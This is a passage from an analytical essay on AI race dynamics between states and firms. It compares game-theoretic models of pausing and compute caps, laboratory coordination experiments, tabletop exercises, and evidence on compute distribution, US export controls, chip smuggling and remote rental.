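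If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. When trust is moderate, there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which neither stops. Better monitoring can then make things worse, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. This can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

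### Pausing in a race that somebody wins

The race between Fudenberg and Koh's firms has no finish line. In the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, and the first to build it ends the race. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Four variables determine the choice:

- The capability gap is the front-runner's advantage in compute, research and economic strength.
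- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control of the system, C, falls on both states and is measured against a safe win, so it can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

Under the winner-only rule, a winner that paused is perfectly safe, and a winner that raced causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Those answers don't compare racing with pausing, so the 15 per cent remains a judgement.

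A pausing state can still win in this model, so "pause" means something like slow, completely safe development, which is closer to a tight compute cap than to a ban. When σ is 0.1, racing against a pausing rival of equal capability raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each would race if it expected the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The table uses their formulas to show the range of C in which each world occurs for fierce enemies (W = 1) when σ is 0.1.

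| Gap (front-runner's chance if both choose alike) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Equal rivals can pause together even when the loss from a catastrophe is fairly small, but they need to trust each other unless that loss is nearly nine times the value of winning. With a gap of 0.2 between them, trust no longer matters, because the front-runner is so likely to win that it would rather pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it races.

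Suppose C is 2 and the gap is 0.2. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If only the laggard races, the front-runner still wins 62 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.7 per cent. A cap in the leading country alone therefore removes most of the danger here, because the leader stops racing and gives up some of its chance of winning in return for safety. Under the same winner-only rule, such a cap doubled the danger in the example from Armstrong and colleagues, because their capped leader keeps racing.

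The remaining 5.7 per cent is inefficient. Compared with a joint pause, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing and the front-runner loses about 0.37, so the front-runner could compensate the laggard for pausing and still be better off.

A difference in how much two states fear losing control is harder to fix. Suppose two equally capable states put C at 10 and at 1. The worried state pauses whatever the other does, and the confident one races. The confident state then wins 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 12.3 per cent, only slightly lower than if both had raced. Roussel and colleagues use the same cost for both states and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that governments have come to see the cost of losing control as higher, but one of their examples is the American executive order on AI safety, which has since been revoked.

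### The price of monitoring

Two governments that prefer a joint pause may still cheat on it. In Gan's agreement game, each government chooses whether to keep its pause or advance in secret. The table gives the payoff to the government making the choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2 and advancing reduces it by 0.8. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

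Each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances. Two governments that choose separately therefore both advance and get 1.0 each. A joint cap would give them 2.5 each, but only if something stops them from cheating.

In the game, that something is monitoring followed by a credible response. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts, because it would rather race for 1.0 than keep waiting for 0.6, and the cheat also gets 1.0. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month and w the response window, meaning the months before a secret advance becomes unanswerable. The chance that the cheat escapes is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

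e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. That isn't much monitoring, because it catches the cheat in time only 32 per cent of the time. But a cheat who loses 1.5 when caught and gains only 0.7 when not caught would rather comply.

Each country must also do better under the agreement than by racing. A joint pause gains each of them 1.5 over racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. If it is shorter, deterring cheating takes so much monitoring that both countries would do better by racing.

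Even when the agreement works, monitoring uses up much of the gain. At the start of the pause, each country's payoff net of monitoring is 1.64, so it keeps 43 per cent of the 1.5 gain. By month 18, it keeps only 3 per cent.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries stop advancing during the pause but keep installing chips. A follower that cheats in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day but has 16 times as much compute. It therefore catches up with the paused leader sooner, although the visible gap between them has not changed.

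| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters it (discoveries a month) | Within what both will pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can't sustain the agreement. A five-year pause, such as the one in the "Plan A" proposal, would last much longer than that. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. If a country needs two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The breakdown date depends on the growth of compute, so a joint cap on installed hardware could delay it, but a cap on training runs alone could not.

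The month depends heavily on invented payoffs. With the risks from Gan's takeoff simulations, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let a cheat go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible until after six months of safety research. The agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28 per cent instead, there is less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends almost as soon as it begins.

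The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the scenario, however, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader but still finish second, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

Other simplifications make an agreement look easier than it would be. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and inspection costs money but doesn't reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. A government that is barely deterred from cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time if it tried. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country will pay for.

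### Do unequal rivals find restraint easier?

The models give different results for unequal rivals. In another model, from *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), a leader and a laggard both do research, and any research can cause accidents that hurt both of them. They can agree that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will share its older discoveries in return.

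| Model | How the danger combines | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Frontier | Can make the leader race |
| Roussel and colleagues | Winner-only | Makes the front-runner pause and can make the laggard race |
| Gan | Rises with each country that advances | Makes an agreement last longer |
| Stafford and Trager | Additive | Helps at first, but can then stop the leader from cooperating |

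Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what a leader loses by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to wait until the follower draws level, so it loses more if its lead is larger. With the earlier numbers and a hazard of 0.02, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is less than about 7.6 years of full-speed progress. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the front-runner can pause and still expect to win, and a larger lead reduces what it loses by pausing.

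In Gan's model, if the follower matches the leader's compute but copies nothing, its catch-up time of 4.4 months is too short for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, an agreement can start, but by Gan's formula it lasts only about five months. If the countries are level in both compute and capability, the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement is possible if six months is enough, but if it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

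A wider gap also helps less if it would give the leader a larger share of control in a race. If the leader would get 55 per cent instead of 50, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and Gan's date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. If ordinary AI advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway, but if they are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

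Stafford and Trager also give a reason to doubt cash side payments. A laggard that takes a lump sum can keep racing, while a leader that pays in instalments will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. This bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

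This conflicts with Gan's finding that a leader gains time by protecting its discoveries, since sharing technology would presumably help the follower catch up sooner. The conflict is smaller if the leader shares only safety methods. Gan finds that if both countries do the same safety research during the pause, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because the research makes cooperation safer without helping the follower catch up faster.

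## Laboratory games on shared risks and unequal stakes

Several of the models above have both a safe and a dangerous equilibrium, and theory alone cannot predict which one real rivals would reach. Polborn assumes that players coordinate on the safest equilibrium. Economists have tested assumptions like this by paying people to play simplified versions of such games.

### When the lowest choice sets everyone's payoff

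The minimum-effort game is a laboratory version of Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. In the version made famous by *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each player privately picks a number from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more effort. A player earns $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus $0.10 times their own number. Everyone earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and $0.70 if all pick 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to pick the same number, whichever number that is, but a player who picks 7 when another picks 1 earns only $0.10.

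Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds and learned the lowest number picked after each one. In the first round, about a third of the students picked 7 and almost nobody picked 1. But within a few rounds the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were picking 1. This was the worst equilibrium, which paid little more than half as much as the best. Students in fixed pairs did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on 7.

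The payoffs help to explain the difference. If the others will all pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is the better bet only when there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all of them pick 7. Suppose a player is 95 per cent sure that each other person will pick 7. In a pair, 7 is clearly the better bet. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others pick 7 is only 49 per cent, so 1 is the better bet even though the player has little doubt about any one person.

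Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about each other. Economists' usual methods for choosing among equilibria had failed to explain the pattern. Players' uncertainty is a reason to doubt Polborn's assumption when there are many players, but less so when there are two.

Even modest increases in group size can matter. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, found a significant difference between groups of three and groups of six. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs and slowly added people who had watched the earlier rounds. Some of these groups kept their effort up at a size where groups that started large collapsed. That suggests starting a compute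 agreement with two countries and admitting others later. Effort also rose substantially when Blume and Ortmann (2007) let players make free, nonbinding announcements of their intended choices before each round.

The students all knew each other's payoffs. *Coordinating with Incomplete Information* (Li, 2023) predicts that effort will be lower at first if payoffs are private, and that the difference will fade as players settle into an equilibrium. Governments choosing compute caps would be in the early rounds, when Li predicts lower effort.

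The same reasoning applies to the worried and the confident country under the weakest-link rule. Suppose each has to choose between a cap of 10 and a cap of 9. A country that chooses 9 while the other stays at 10 loses 0.5. If both choose 9, the worried country gains 3.5 and the confident one gains 0.5. The worried country should therefore choose 9 if it sees at least a one-in-eight chance that the other will, but the confident country needs at least an even chance, as the students did. So the confident country has to trust its rival more, even though it too would prefer both caps to be 9 rather than 10.

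### Reaching a target or probably losing everything

In 2008 Milinski and colleagues devised a game in which a shared danger disappears only if the players' combined contributions reach a target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what is left of their own money. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they know in advance. The experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so players did not get it back.

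The table compares each player's expected payoff if everybody pays a fair share of €20 with the expected payoff if nobody pays. There were ten groups at each level of risk.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money if all pay €20 | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

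At a 90 per cent risk of loss, cooperating is worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half of the groups still failed. Fear clearly matters, since no group succeeded at the lowest risk, but it did not make success reliable. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin. This was the worst result, because they had paid most of the cost and still faced the loss. Two governments that each cap compute slightly too loosely could make the same mistake if the danger has a sharp threshold.

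Communication helps in this game too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 and 11 played with group targets of 20 units per person. Groups that could exchange a few simple messages about their mood and expectations did better at every size, though larger groups still reached the target less often.

Another variant bears on whether countries need one global agreement. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, argued for a polycentric approach, in which many smaller bodies act alongside global ones. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports a test of this approach with student volunteers in the same kind of game, and the results favoured it. But every contribution in the game counts towards the target, whoever makes it, so the result does not carry over to frontier risk.

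### Unequal wealth

Tavoni and colleagues (2011) again gave all six players €40, set the chance of loss at 50 per cent and let a computer make the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, the computer took €2 a round from everybody. In the others, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, leaving the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40. The players then made their own choices for seven rounds. In some groups, they could also announce non-binding pledges.

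| | Groups that reached the target, no pledges | Groups that reached the target, with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality appears to hurt and pledges appear to repair most of the damage, but with ten groups in each version, the difference between five and two could easily be chance. The unequal groups did have a harder job, because they had to find a split of the remaining payments that benefited both rich and poor. If everybody pays the same from the fourth round on, the poor end up with €14, which is also what they can expect on average if nobody pays any more. If the rich pay enough to bring everyone to €20, the rich gain nothing over letting the effort fail. Any split in between benefits both sides.

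Poorer players tend to contribute too much. In *Resource heterogeneity*, players received random starting sums of €20 to €60, and those with less money carried a disproportionate share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern. This is surprising because the richer players had more to lose from a catastrophe and so had a stronger selfish reason to prevent it. If countries behaved the same way, those with the most compute would not make the largest cuts, whereas the efficient caps in the additive example require the largest cuts from the confident country.

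Countries differ in more than wealth. These players all faced the same known probability of disaster, so they could not disagree about the danger, whereas governments disagree about the danger of AI.

### When nobody knows where the danger point lies

*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a game played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, but neither was binding.

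Most groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. They did about as well when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, contributions collapsed, typically to less than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold, a player who expects the others to supply 135 chips can avoid a €15 loss by buying the last 15 for €6. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole would gain €2 from it. Cheap chips alone can't get the group past 100, so a selfish player buys nothing, and the incentives are again those of Ana and Ben's street.

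By the same arithmetic, buying an expensive chip becomes worthwhile for the buyer when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often cooperated when the range was small and nearly always failed to when it was large. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) reach a related theoretical conclusion, that whether cooperation is feasible can depend on how steeply risk falls as contributions rise.

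This may be the most worrying laboratory result for compute caps. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a system that its developers can't control, or whether such a point exists, so nobody could defend a range as narrow as the one the students needed. If such a point does exist, research that located it more precisely would help an agreement more than research on how bad the disaster would be.

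### An AI race between pairs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the only human experiment I know of that presents the game as an AI race. It paired 338 people recruited online, almost half of them South African, and told them to act as rival companies. They earned £2 for taking part and up to £5 more.

Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which was split in a tie. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by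 a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The setback therefore hurt only the player who caused it, so the game fits none of the four rules for combining risks. It can show how people respond to a rival, but not whether they neglect harm to others.

With a maximum of 60 per cent, two players who always chose safe could expect about £1.18 each, and two who always chose unsafe about £0.54. At both 60 and 90 per cent, a player did best to match a rival who always chose safe or always chose unsafe. The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one, like the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model. After the first round, players chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. They did so 64 per cent of the time at a maximum of 10 per cent, where both did slightly better by choosing unsafe.

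The data supported neither of the experimenters' two preregistered predictions, that a higher maximum would make people choose more safely (comparing 60 with 90 per cent) and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The clearest pattern, found afterwards, was that players whose rival had just chosen unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it themselves.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignores these combinations shows no sign that falling behind makes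 people less safe. So I put much more weight on imitation than on position, and imitation supports the idea that a government's cap could influence its rival's.

### Tabletop exercises

Policy experts have also simulated AI races in tabletop games, which have far richer rules than laboratory experiments but much weaker controls. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually represent the United States, China and technology companies from each country. Games take four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Teams can keep their research and policy moves secret, and a facilitator decides the consequences.

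Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually raced one another and left safety until late. Teams often signed agreements and then secretly worked on forbidden projects. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Good endings nearly always required coordination, which worked best when players began building trust early and agreed on strict verification. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it.

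Early versions included teams with no advanced AI research and no direct authority over anyone who did it. These teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome, which fits the view that a cap in such a country achieves very little.

These lessons come from three facilitators who had also designed the game, and who relied on their memories and on written records of 17 of the 43 games. They do not report how many agreements held. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and the conference games all took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. The facilitators' own beliefs also shape the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, rather than the players on the Chinese team, then decided that this had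 made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The rules also specify how risks combine. Each team that completes the most advanced AI rolls dice for its own safety, and one failure spoils the ending for everyone. The risks are independent in the game, but that is not evidence that real AI risks are.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, reports six runs of a different kind of exercise, in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, China was spending $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 12 months. Later an American company claimed to have built it and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to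 give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

People with the same briefing and the same national interest therefore chose opposite policies depending on what they feared, as the models with unequal fear assume. But nobody played China, so the exercise can't show how a rival would respond to an American cap.

### From players to governments

A laboratory game can show whether people reach the good equilibrium when they know the payoffs and have no reason to cheat. If they often fail even then, shared interest alone is not a safe basis for an agreement between states. However, the large groups in the minimum-effort game could not talk to each other, while governments can talk, inspect and write treaties. The pairs, who did well, more closely resemble two countries at the frontier. But both members of a pair had the same payoffs and saw the result of every round immediately, and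 Gan's agreement game shows that restraint is much harder when cheating is hidden.

The stakes in these games differ from those of a real catastrophe in kind as well as size. A student who misses the target loses money that the experimenter handed over an hour earlier, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm people who took no part in the decision. Governments also answer to voters, companies and generals, and the officials who bear the burden of a cap this year may be out of office when the benefit arrives. It is unclear which way these differences bias the results. Officials might take a real catastrophe more seriously than students take the loss of €20, or they might treat it as too remote to matter.

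Longer games and more senior players remove some of these doubts. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* uses data from Spanish experiments in which groups of six played the target game once a day for 28 days. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises for which RAND and its partners brought together 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France. But the exercises concerned accidents and misuse, and no team played a rival state.

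More realistic games could show how people with unequal stakes behave under each rule, but not which rule governs the danger from AI, because the experimenter always chooses the rule. None of these games combines a race, a catastrophe that hits both sides and players who stand to lose different amounts. An experimenter could combine all three by changing the race between pairs so that one player's setback wiped out both players' money, and by giving one player £10 to lose and the other £2.

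## Observed limits on compute and how far they hold

The experimenter in a laboratory game decides how much each player can contribute, but companies have already installed most of the world's AI chips in one country, which largely determines whose cap could matter.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker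 on average.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large clusters instead and found a similar split, with 75 per cent of performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

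If risk is additive and proportional to compute, halving American compute would reduce risk by 36 per cent, halving China's would reduce it by 5 per cent, and halving that of all other countries combined would reduce it by 9 per cent. Under the frontier rule, an American cap is the one that matters, at least until Chinese systems catch up. Under the weakest-link rule, we can infer very little from national shares of compute, because a careless developer needs only enough to build one dangerous system, and a tenth of the world's supply may well be enough.

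The shares are a rough guide. They count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information about them is public. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Compute for training frontier models is more concentrated than total AI compute. The United States and China account for nearly all of this training compute in Poleg's chart, which uses Epoch's database of notable models. A cap in any other country would therefore restrict almost no frontier training today.

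Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American regulators would have few owners to police under a hardware cap, though these companies rent much of their capacity to others.

### Caps that one country sets for another

The closest things to national compute caps so far are limits that the United States set for other countries. It began restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department added less powerful chips and widened its licence requirements to 43 countries, because China was evading the rules through third countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

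Evasion of American export controls probably overstates how much companies would evade a cap set by their own government. A government that caps its own developers wants the cap to hold and can send inspectors, whereas China never agreed to the American limits and its companies gain by evading them. The controls also restrict the supply of chips but not the size of a training run, so a Chinese company with enough chips can pool them for a run of any size.

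Capping a follower's compute also does not directly reduce frontier risk. In Gan's simulations, a cap let the leader pause safely for slightly longer, but this helps only if the leader pauses.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the compute that sellers could export to most countries. Some allies were exempt, and universities placing small orders needed no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, objected that the rule would stifle competition and do nothing for American security. The rule is probably the closest any government has come to setting numerical compute limits for individual countries.

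The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the withdrawal notice states the rule "has never been enforced". Its effect on anyone's compute therefore cannot be measured.

In the additive model, efficient caps are tighter where compute is less valuable or more dangerous. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, largely by how far the US government trusted them, and set no ceiling for the United States. Trust may be a fair proxy for the risk that chips or models get stolen. But the United States had almost three quarters of the compute, and under either the additive or the frontier rule, its restraint would have been worth more than any other country's.

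The rule also had a political drawback. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that relying too heavily on restrictions alienates allies and encourages them to look for other suppliers, and reports that even close allies have called for AI compute that doesn't come from the United States. If they got it, Washington would lose the leverage that made the ceilings possible.

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

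The controls made chips scarce. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a lack of compute constrains Chinese developers, especially start-ups.

Chinese chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By then, according to Epoch, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, and would get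 nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 100 times as much compute as Huawei.

The largest Chinese sites are also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The capacity of individual sites matters more for a single large training run than a country's total capacity does.

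Tighter US export controls helped Huawei in China. When Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling there, official exports paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute by rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds that rated speed may not reflect real performance.

A limit of this kind can change with the politics of the country that sells the chips, and American policy has also loosened at times. Since January 2026, Washington has considered applications to sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

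Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and it performed about as well. By October 2026 the United States had roughly 16 times as much compute for training, but leading Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. Both figures come from a study by the Institute for Progress, an American research group, as reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

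According to the market commentator Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, the study's reasoning is that a 16-fold advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers learned nothing from American models, but that distillation from those models closes roughly half of that lead. China's government rejects accusations that its developers distil aggressively.

If the estimate is right, it supports Lifland and colleagues' argument that a cap in the leading country would slow the follower too. But it can't replace Gan's 81 per cent, because that figure is the share of the follower's initial speed that comes from copying, while the study estimates how much of a gap copying has closed.

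Chan blames China's shortage on limited capital as well as the controls, and China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But low revenue is also partly an effect of the shortage, because a company short of chips can't serve many customers. Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

### Smuggled and rented chips

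A restriction in one country can push activity into another, as in carbon leakage. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI based the estimate on reports of diverted shipments and of chips on sale inside China, and some chips may appear in both kinds of report. Trade records are also consistent with diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

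If the rest of the total is right, the range for smuggling alone puts China's compute anywhere between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 9 to 17 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments that agreed to limit installed hardware would face this uncertainty at the start, although inspectors with access could reduce it.

Companies also moved demand abroad without smuggling anything. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls tightened (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. American officials had earlier advised that export rules did not cover services that only provided computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*,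 2026), so many companies thought the rentals were legal.

The Institute for Progress study puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million that Chinese companies use remotely through foreign clouds. It projects 8.8 million in 2027, 2.8 million of them remote, which would raise the rented share from 22 to 32 per cent. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million. Some of the difference is six months of growth, but it also shows how uncertain these totals are.

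The United States responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly.

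This works like a hardware cap on rented compute, with an exception for licence holders. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them at full speed would take five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26. Real runs are slower. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the count applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A company might therefore rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites, and better methods for training across scattered hardware would make this more useful.

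### Would American developers move?

Chinese companies moved their demand because a foreign government cut off their supply. American developers have not faced a comparable restriction, because current laws impose duties on large training runs but do not forbid any. The best available evidence of how they might respond to one is where companies build data centres.

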